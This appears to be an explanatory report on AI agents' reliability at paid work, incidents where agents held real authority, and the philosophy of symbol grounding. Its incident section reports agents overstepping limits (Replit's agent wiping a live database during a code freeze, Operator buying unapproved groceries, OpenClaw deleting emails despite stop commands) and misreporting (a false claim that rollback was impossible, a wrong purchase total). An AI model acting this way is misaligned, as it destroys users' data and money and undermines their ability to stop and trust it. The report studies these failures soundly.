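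Mollick found a milder version of the problem when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model wrote material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also confidently interpreted poems without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick isn't sure how much of this came from the model's poor taste and how much from his vague request.

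One likely reason for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check success, as it can for mathematics and the large coding projects that agents have completed. It is much harder to use when people disagree about what good work is or can't judge the result for months.

### Lack of skill, inconsistency or strict grading?

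An agent may score low because it can't do the work, because it does the work well only some of the time, or because the graders reject work for a single fault. The remedy depends on the cause. An inconsistent agent may only need several attempts and a good way to choose among them, but more attempts won't help an agent that lacks the skill.

Strict grading has a large effect. At Epoch, the same work scored 65% with partial credit and would have scored zero under a pass-or-fail rule. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. It would complete 2.5% of projects without a fault if it met each requirement 69% of the time, and 15.8% if it met each one 83% of the time. So a sixfold rise in the automation rate could come from a fairly modest improvement in the work. Going from 90% to 99% on each requirement would raise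 the rate from 35% to 90%, so agents could become employable quite suddenly. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but modest improvements should still raise the rate sharply wherever one serious fault ruins a project.

Strict grading is still fair, because a client can't use a ring design with bad prongs, however good the rest is. Pass-or-fail scores are closer to what a client who wants finished work needs to know, though partial credit is better for tracking progress.

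It is much harder to separate lack of skill from inconsistency. If Fable 5 had a 15.8% chance of success on every freelance project, ten independent attempts would produce at least one acceptable result on 82% of projects. If it always succeeded on the same 38 projects, more attempts would add nothing. The automation rate would be 15.8% in both cases. Epoch allowed only one attempt per task, so we can't distinguish these cases from its scores either.

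Some of the evidence points to missing skill. An agent with even a 5% chance on each of 60 tasks would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, so a score of zero on a large set of tasks is unlikely to be bad luck. Fable 5's zero on the top tier of Agents' Last Exam therefore suggests that it couldn't do that work at all in June, provided the tier has enough tasks. The Center for AI Safety also finds that whole types of work, such as transcribing music, remain out of reach, which suggests missing skill because random lapses would be spread more evenly.

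Games are a useful test of reliability because researchers can repeat them many times. In Epoch's tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that requires a long series of decisions, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart put the best human players at about 85% on the hardest setting. So the model can act very reliably for a long time without help when the goal is clear and the game is easy enough for it. Inconsistency alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for its failures at paid work, though a card game has fixed rules and doesn't require understanding what a client wants.

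To settle the question, testers would need to run the same agent several times on each project and have people judge every result. That would be expensive, because five attempts at all 240 freelance projects would give the evaluators 1,200 pieces of work to examine for each model, and the automated judge isn't accurate enough to replace them.

### When a low success rate is worth paying for

An agent can save money even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project, the agent's attempt costs $150, and the client spends $50 worth of time checking the result. If the client hires the professional whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money when its success rate is above 20%. At a 15.8% success rate, the average cost is $1,042, slightly more than hiring the professional from the start. At 30%, it is $900. For a $2,000 project with the same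 agent and checking costs, the threshold is 10%.

The client can improve on these figures by giving the agent only the types of work it does well, as Epoch now does with basic charts. Partly finished work may also save the professional some time. But the calculation assumes that the client can recognize a bad result for $50. Proper checking may cost far more when a picture doesn't show that a 3D model is broken, or a research report doesn't show that an experiment was faulty. A client who skips the check may lose money because of the mistake later.

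## What has gone wrong when agents had real authority?

Agents with access to live accounts have deleted a company's database, bought groceries that nobody ordered and thrown away a researcher's email. In each case the user or the developer had required the agent to wait for approval, but as far as public reports show, nothing outside the model enforced that rule.

### The Replit database

Replit sells a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The sequence of events below combines Fortune's report (2025) with SaaStr's own account.

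1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without approval. He repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters.
2. The agent queried the database and got empty results.
3. It ran destructive commands on the live database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.
4. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback wouldn't work.
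5. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

The agent could do this because it had direct access to live data while developing the app. The development and live versions shared one database, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. The false answer about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it.

Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will output something plausible whether or not it matches what happened inside the network. Nobody outside Replit can tell from the public record why empty results led to a deletion.

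Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. These changes limit the damage a wrong command can do, but they don't make the model more likely to obey an instruction to stop making changes.

### The Operator eggs

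Operator was an early OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to grocery delivery services, which also let it use the credit cards saved there.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but with a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to the delivery service Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app showed a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

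OpenAI had anticipated this kind of mistake, and its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only case. It also promised to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. That suggests the model had to recognize when a purchase needed approval, and that the browser would complete the order if the model failed to do so.

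In the same week, Operator misread the price of a cheaper internet plan. The website displayed a saving of $13 a month as "-$13", and Operator reported that the plan cost $13 a month. The mistake cost nothing because Fowler looked at the page before agreeing to anything.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

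Yue attributes what followed to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a long run approaches the limit, the scaffold replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she believes the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. If so, the model made every later choice from text that still described the cleaning job but not the restriction.

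Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshot. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. One command included a comment with the instruction to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue had to run to the computer to end the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

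Compaction is a good explanation for why the deletions started, since the same instruction had worked on the small inbox. It doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting emails after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages while the deletions were under way. The scaffold may have held her messages until the current job ended, or the model may have received them and continued. Yue also said she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

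When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This reply doesn't disprove the compaction theory, because Yue's question had just put the instruction back into the model's input, which may not have contained it an hour earlier. The agent also saved a new rule to its memory, to get approval before acting. A memory file may survive compaction better than a chat message does, but the rule is still an instruction that the agent could violate.

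### Anthropic's shop

Each of these reports covers a failure that lasted a few minutes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about a month in 2025, during which an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with tools for searching the web, keeping notes, messaging and setting prices. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, stocked the shop's fridge.

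Claudius lost money, partly because employees enjoyed talking it into discounts, but it also made many mistakes without that pressure. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

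For about a day, Claudius also wrote messages as if it were a person. It referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this or why it stopped.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (2025) describes newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and stricter procedures.

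| Problem in phase one | What Anthropic changed | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost | The inventory tool always displays the purchase cost | Weeks with a loss became rare |
| Careless quotes | Claudius had to research price and delivery time before answering | Prices and waiting times rose but became more realistic |
| Too many discounts and gifts | A second agent acted as chief executive, and the prompts became firmer | Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half, but refunds tripled |

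Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes. It is less sure that the chief executive agent helped. That agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so its approval added little protection. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts in overlapping steps, so no one can tell from its profit figures how much each change helped.

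Claudius still made mistakes that an experienced manager would probably avoid. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large January delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When shoplifting was reported, it offered a staff member a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and outside its authority. People had to step in both times. They also controlled the spending, because Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay suppliers itself. A person could therefore catch a wrong order before paying for it, whereas Operator bought the eggs without that check.

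Newer models do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515 over five runs, compared with $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real shops remain harder to run. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats a local news report that the store had no customers and was losing money quickly, though a shop can fail for reasons unrelated to its agent.

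### Four causes

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost instruction | OpenClaw probably lost the order to wait when its scaffold shortened the text |
| Misread state | Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and Claudius gave out a false payment account |
| Unclear request | An agent asked to clean up a folder has to guess which files matter |
| Excess permission | The agents could write to a live database, use saved cards and delete email |

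The clean-up example comes from a study by Yubin Qu and colleagues, which SmarterArticles summarizes. Claude Code deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a live system's credentials. The Operator purchase is a weaker example of an unclear request because "find" doesn't mean "buy". Still, Fowler's suggestion to add eggs and check the final price gave the agent a reason to go as far as the checkout.

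In all three incidents, the agent had more permission than it needed. Excess permission largely determines how much damage a wrong action does, though it doesn't explain why the agent chose that action. With read-only access, OpenClaw could still have lost the instruction, but it would have produced nothing worse than an unwanted list. Permission rules are therefore an obvious remedy, whatever caused the mistake.

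The other three causes don't explain the Replit deletion well. The model apparently had the instruction to freeze changes and didn't follow it. The request was clear, and no account suggests that the instruction dropped out of the model's input. Misreading the empty results as a sign of a broken database may have contributed, but the agent still had instructions to leave the database alone.

### Why incidents give no rate

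An incident shows that a failure is possible and how bad it can be. A detailed account can also reveal the mechanism, such as compaction. Incident reports can't show how often a failure happens, because people rarely report the runs in which an agent sorted an inbox without deleting anything.

The failure rate is *R*/(*Nq*), where *R* is the number of published incidents, *N* is the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred, and *q* is the share of failures that become public. For most agents, outsiders know neither *N* nor *q*. Ten published deletions would mean a rate of one in 1,000 if agents had made 10,000 such runs and every deletion became public, but one in a million if they had made a billion runs and only one deletion in 100 became public.

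For the same reason, a product with many reported incidents may just have many users, and reports can increase while the product gets safer. *q* also varies a lot with the person affected. Lemkin, Fowler and Yue all had an audience, and Fowler noticed the purchase only because his bank's card app sent an alert. Nobody may ever notice a wrong calendar entry.

Uneventful runs can mislead if they took place under easier conditions. Yue had weeks of them on a test inbox, but it was too small to trigger compaction, so they provided almost no evidence about the risk on her real inbox.

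Incident records can also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Fortune reported that Lemkin had recovered the data. Windows Central later described the deleted database as a "code base". Anyone who counts severe incidents from such summaries will repeat these errors.

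### Exceeding authority in tests

In a controlled test, researchers can count every run. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, and turned them into 286 tasks in simulated workplaces, shops and homes.

Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions the user didn't authorize. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but exceeds its authority by also using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. Every task can be completed without unauthorized actions, but the simulation never blocks them, so only the model's own choices prevent them.

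Four models attempted every task in three scaffolds and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same scaffold. More reasoning made almost no difference on average (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Unauthorized actions were about as common in the runs that completed the task (19.1%), all of which an ordinary benchmark would have passed.

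Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation that had already led an agent astray, or a variation on one, so their results don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. If agents never overstepped in other situations, the rate would be about 0.2% if 1% of a user's real tasks contained such a situation, and nearly 10% if half did. The true share is unknown. On the other hand, the test misses any unauthorized action that isn't on a task's list, and its five-minute runs are too short for many problems that build up over a long job.

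The 19.2% also includes errors prompted by malicious messages, which appear in 118 of the tasks. Leaving those tasks out would probably not lower the rate, because in 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than with a malicious message (17.6%).

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they contacted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented unauthorized actions, since agents may both ask more and overstep less when they are more cautious. The simulated user also refused every prohibited action that an agent proposed, while a busy person might approve some.

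### Senseless goals and careless sharing

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, working with Microsoft and Nvidia, studied a related failure they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe, impossible or senseless in context. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports a figure of 80% from these tests, but describes it both as the share of models with the problem and as how often agents take potentially harmful actions. It is more likely a share of test runs, since no whole number of models out of nine comes to exactly 80%. Cawley also writes that the errors damage "the company" 41% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a laboratory test. The tests are good evidence that the tendency was common among the models of 2025, but these figures shouldn't be read as failure rates at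 work.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues at government institutes in Singapore and South Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 routine tasks, with no attacker involved. In one task, an assistant has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include an internal reminder to decide whether to sue that company, and the assistant should send that reminder only to colleagues.

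Each institute built its own version of all 12 tasks and ran each model ten times per task. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The other runs included some that were safe but made a mistake in the work, and some that broke a safety criterion by reading records they didn't need rather than by leaking data. A run had to meet every criterion to count, and agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every set of results.

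Agents that did the work correctly often failed to handle data carefully. On a task that involved reporting software vulnerabilities, the agents met at least 97% of the criteria for correct work, but only 10% of runs met all the criteria for safe handling. Results also depended on the details of the test. On Singapore's six tasks, 58.3% of the best model's runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore's version, compared with 35.0% in Korea's.

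That model handled data safely in 119 of 120 runs on Singapore's tasks, which included onboarding employees and answering customers. On Korea's tasks, several of which involved moving internal material to a public page, it did so in only 60 of 106 runs. A company that had tested it only on Singapore's tasks would have had almost no warning that it would handle data unsafely so often on Korea's.

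## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

When a customer-service agent outputs "your parcel has arrived", the customer takes "parcel" to refer to a particular box. The symbol grounding problem is the question of what, if anything, connects the word to the box apart from the customer's interpretation. Philosophers call meaning extrinsic if it depends on an outside interpreter, and intrinsic if it doesn't. If ants happen to walk in a line that spells "parcel", the word has only extrinsic meaning, because only a reader connects it to parcels.

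Whether a word refers to something is separate from whether the sentence is true. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's shop, promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer, which it didn't have. The word "blazer" could still have referred to blazers, even though the promise was absurd. A system might also refer to things without understanding them or being conscious.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

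The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its name in *The symbol grounding problem* (1990). He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up the word for "horse" and finds other Chinese words, whose entries contain still more Chinese words. Someone could memorize the whole dictionary without finding out which animal the word refers to. Harnad pointed out that codebreakers can decipher unknown languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world.

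Harnad was criticising the symbolic AI of the time, in which programs followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. A program might have a rule that anything labelled HORSE also gets the label ANIMAL. If a programmer replaced HORSE with X17 throughout, the program would work exactly as before, so the connection with horses must have been in the programmer's mind. He calls such meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

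The argument draws heavily on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980). Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive sensible answers, although he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols could become connected to things, and he thought it had an answer.

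Later writers often merge the two stories. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, puts the Chinese-Chinese dictionary inside Searle's room. The stories differ because Searle's instructions are good enough to produce the right replies, whereas a dictionary has no instructions for replying. In this respect, a modern chatbot is more like the room.

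Harnad's own solution starts with perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) traces how it builds up from two abilities, discrimination and identification:

1. The senses produce an iconic representation, a copy that preserves the shape of what they received. By comparing such copies, a system can discriminate, meaning that it can judge whether two inputs differ and by how much.
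2. The system learns which features reliably separate horses from everything else, and keeps only those. With this categorical representation it can identify a horse and attach a name to it.
3. The names become elementary symbols, which the system can combine into descriptions of new things.

In Harnad's example, somebody who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then recognize the first zebra they meet. So a speaker needs first-hand contact with some things to begin with, but not with everything they talk about. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features. In *Language Writ Large* (2024) he adds that there would be no grounding problem if words looked or sounded like the things they name, because the resemblance would link them.

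### The octopus and the bear

A large language model learns from far more text than any dictionary contains, and it learns how people use words as well as how they define them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that this makes no difference. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable and gets very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself.

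In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps the undersea cable that two castaways use to exchange messages, learns the patterns in what they write, and begins replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who has only a few sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

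Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model is a system that learns only by predicting text.
2. Meaning is the relation between a piece of text and what the speaker intends to communicate with it.
3. The training text contains only the text half of that relation.

*Climbing towards NLU* concludes that a language model has "a priori no way to learn meaning". This conclusion depends largely on the paper's explicit definitions of a language model and of meaning, and it is hard to reject for anyone who accepts them.

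The story of the bear also predicts how the octopus will behave, and that prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to the sort of question the octopus was supposed to fail, such as how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The bear tests whether the octopus's reply is useful, which is a separate question from whether its words refer. Good advice wouldn't prove that the octopus was talking about bears, since it might have intercepted hundreds of messages on the subject, and a castaway who panics and gives terrible advice is still talking about bears.

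One reply to Bender and Koller is that text is connected to the world, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Words for related things therefore tend to appear together. Even word order carries information. In "veni, vidi, vici", Caesar lists the events in the order they happened. This is surely right, but carrying information isn't the same as referring, since tree rings carry information about past rainfall without being statements about rain.

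Another reply is that speakers can inherit reference from a community. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in such chains.

The uranium example shows that a speaker can borrow the reference of some words, but it leaves open whether a speaker could borrow the reference of all of them. Somebody who has never seen uranium has still seen metal, felt heat and lifted heavy things, just as Harnad's learner had seen horses and stripes before hearing about zebras. A model that learns only from text would have to borrow the reference of every word, with no first-hand experience to connect any of them to.

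Training has also changed since 2020, and developers now train many models on images and people's judgements of the models' answers as well as text. Bender and Koller's definition of a language model excludes these systems, so their argument doesn't strictly apply to them. It still applies to a network that has only learned to predict text, and anyone who claims that the newer models' words refer to things has to show that images or feedback connect the words to those things in the right way.

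Whether a language model's words refer to anything is still debated. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, say the most commonly accepted view is that text-only models lack grounding, and the *Primer* still teaches that text is ungrounded.

### Five things called grounding

Modern networks represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than as a symbol with an arbitrary shape. Training moves the vectors of similarly used words closer together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because a vector's position depends on its relations to other vectors and something must still connect the whole collection to the world. They call this the vector grounding problem.

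Part of the confusion, they argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images, sounds or movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | An interpretation that two speakers have settled on in conversation |
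| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a system's representations to anything outside them. The other four connect one representation to another, so they don't settle whether a model's words refer to anything. A customer-service agent that looks up an order has epistemic grounding, but something must still make the database entry refer to a parcel. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same difficulty for Harnad's solution, because a stored image of a horse also needs something to make it represent a horse. They allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

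For an account of reference, they turn to philosophical theories of how states of the brain come to be about things. Most of these theories share three conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, become active when there is an edge in view.
- The system uses that information, for example to find food.
- Carrying the information is the state's function, because evolution or learning preserved the state for doing so.

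The third condition makes error possible. Certain optical illusions activate edge-detecting cells when there is no edge. The cells are misrepresenting the scene, rather than just responding to something else, because their function is to detect edges.

A language model could meet the first two conditions fairly easily. Its internal states carry information about the world through text that people wrote, and those states affect its output. The third is harder to meet because pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token.

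Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on the training after pretraining, in which raters compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. If raters prefer the more accurate answer, this training preserves internal states that help the model produce true statements. Those states then have a standard of success that depends on the facts. The model can still make mistakes, just as the edge-detecting cells can.

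The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from what gives it meaning, since very simple animals have meaningful internal states without being impressive. That seems a good answer, but there is a more serious weakness. The raters prefer answers that agree with them, which may lead training to preserve states that track their opinions instead of the facts. Rewarding a model when its repaired code passes a test would avoid this problem, at least for code.

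They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation is an efficient way to predict the text. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found that it encoded each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it was using the encoding.

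But the list of moves determines an Othello position, so the network could work out the board without any information from outside the text. If a courier has delivered a parcel to the wrong house, nobody can work out its location without such information. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

Suppose a computer sets a new network's numbers at random and happens to produce an exact copy of a trained model. The copy would give the same answers as the original, but on their theory its words would refer to nothing, because no learning process had given its internal states a function. They accept this odd result, and add that even brief training would start to change it. If their theory is right, no test of a model's answers could settle whether its words refer. An investigator would also need to know how the model was trained.

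### Do cameras and bodies help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude from the theory that a model needs neither images nor a body for its words to refer to things. A text-only model with the right kind of feedback meets all three conditions.

They argue that images and bodies aren't sufficient for reference either. CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions, and in their view its training requires no further contact with the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so attaching the robot doesn't change what, if anything, the model's words refer to. RT-2 is different because its developers trained it further to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. That training favours internal states that help the robot handle real objects, so it could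 strengthen reference.

The point about SayCan is convincing, but the point about CLIP is less so. Whether "a dog on a beach" is the right caption for a photo usually depends on whether the photo shows a dog on a beach. That test looks about as closely tied to the world as a rater's opinion of which answer is more accurate.

Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, agree that attaching sensors or a robot isn't enough, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think a body is necessary and that today's robots use theirs in the wrong way. If you can't read Aramaic, they argue, seeing the object that an Aramaic word names will help only if the object is already somewhat familiar. Otherwise the object is one more unexplained symbol. They hold that meaning requires a body that takes an active part in perceiving and thinking, experience that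 builds up over time, and a social life.

### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make the most detailed case against reference in language models. They conclude that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They express their argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them.

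Their framework compares two routes from a person's question *h* to a set of statements about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them, which gives the set *P*human(*h*). On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces text and the person interprets the text, which gives the set *P*AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*)

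An answer is sound if every statement in it is also in the human set. Otherwise the model has hallucinated. Suppose Alice asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, although incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination because soil isn't in the set. A refusal to answer is always sound because it contains no statements.

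By this definition, a model hallucinates when its sources don't support its output, whether or not the output is true. A model that repeats an error from its sources isn't hallucinating. A support chatbot for the payments company Klarna is hallucinating if it answers a request for Python code with correct code, because its assigned sources cover only customer service.

The conclusion about grounding depends on another part of the framework, which holds that people have a direct link to the world through experience and the model does not. In this picture, the human reader makes the only step from text to meaning, at the end, so the model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" but not that Paris is the capital of France.

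The mathematics is useful for defining a hallucination, but it can't establish that conclusion, because Floridi and colleagues left the link to experience out of the model's route when they drew the diagram. The soundness formula has no term for reference, so Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept it and dispute only who or what performs the last step. Floridi and colleagues also claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but the framework doesn't show this, because it counts refusals as sound.

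Floridi and colleagues also reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if a model's internal states track features of the world, the tracking depends on connections that human authors made. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence but deny that it matters, because how a word came to refer is a separate question from whether it refers, and people also rely on others for what "uranium" refers to. Floridi and colleagues partly concede this when they list reading historical documents among the ways an author can be connected to Paris. So borrowing reference from others can't by itself disqualify a model's words from referring. The remaining difference, and the weak point in the uranium example, is that a human borrower has some first-hand experience and the model has none.

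A second proposed difference is responsibility. If someone claims that Paris is the capital of France, we can ask them for reasons and blame them if they are wrong. We don't treat chatbots this way. In 2024, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had invented. This difference is real, but it seems to have little to do with reference. A toddler who points at a dog and says "dog" is referring to the dog, although nobody would hold the toddler responsible for the claim.

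Floridi and colleagues don't think cameras would help a language model's words refer to things, because a digital photo is another representation that people made. They extend the point to robots, whose sensors also deliver digital data. But the human eye also converts light into nerve signals, and we still say that people see the world. To distinguish people from robots, Floridi and colleagues rely on the richness of human experience. This shifts the dispute from reference to whether a machine can have experiences, which analyzing its words can't settle.

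### Grounding in a digital world

Ma and Narayanan define grounding less strictly. On their definition, symbols gain meaning when something assigns them consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. They argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

Their argument starts with four properties drawn from five established definitions of intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They accept that prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. They argue that the other three do, because an agent can't pursue a goal or learn from its experience unless something makes some states better than others, and it can't learn about causes unless its actions have consistent effects. The environment needn't be physical, since a digital one can also have consistent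 rules and give feedback.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate the idea with an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It looks for work it can sell, writes small programs, compares the returns and drops the methods that pay badly. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past checks designed to block bots, but only on the agent's instructions. Critics could reply that the human is serving as the agent's body. A bigger problem is that the definition of grounding is very easy to meet. A chess program meets it by receiving consistent feedback from the rules of chess, but few people would say that the program had solved Harnad's problem. Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, because their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

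Their view does draw attention to the fact, hidden by the octopus story, that many of the things a software agent deals with are digital. When a coding agent outputs the name of a file, the name refers to something the agent can open, change and delete, and the result of each action comes back into its input. Its contact with the file is about as direct as the programmer's. By contrast, a customer-service agent can access an order's status in the database but has no contact with the parcel except through that record. Grounding may therefore vary from word to word within the same system, so "is the model grounded?" may be too coarse a question.

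### Similar maps from different data

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) hypothesize that networks trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share an underlying structure. They review evidence that networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures don't organize things very differently. One might expect larger differences if meaning depended entirely on how a system came into contact with the world.

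One way to check this is representational similarity analysis. A researcher picks a list of items, measures how similarly each of two networks represents every pair, and compares the two sets of similarities. Suppose the similarities in a text network are 0.9 for cat and kitten, 0.2 for cat and truck, and 0.1 for kitten and truck, while those in an image network are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The pairs are in the same order in both networks, so the rank correlation is 1. The method compares the pattern of similarities among each network's vectors without comparing one network's vectors directly with the other's.

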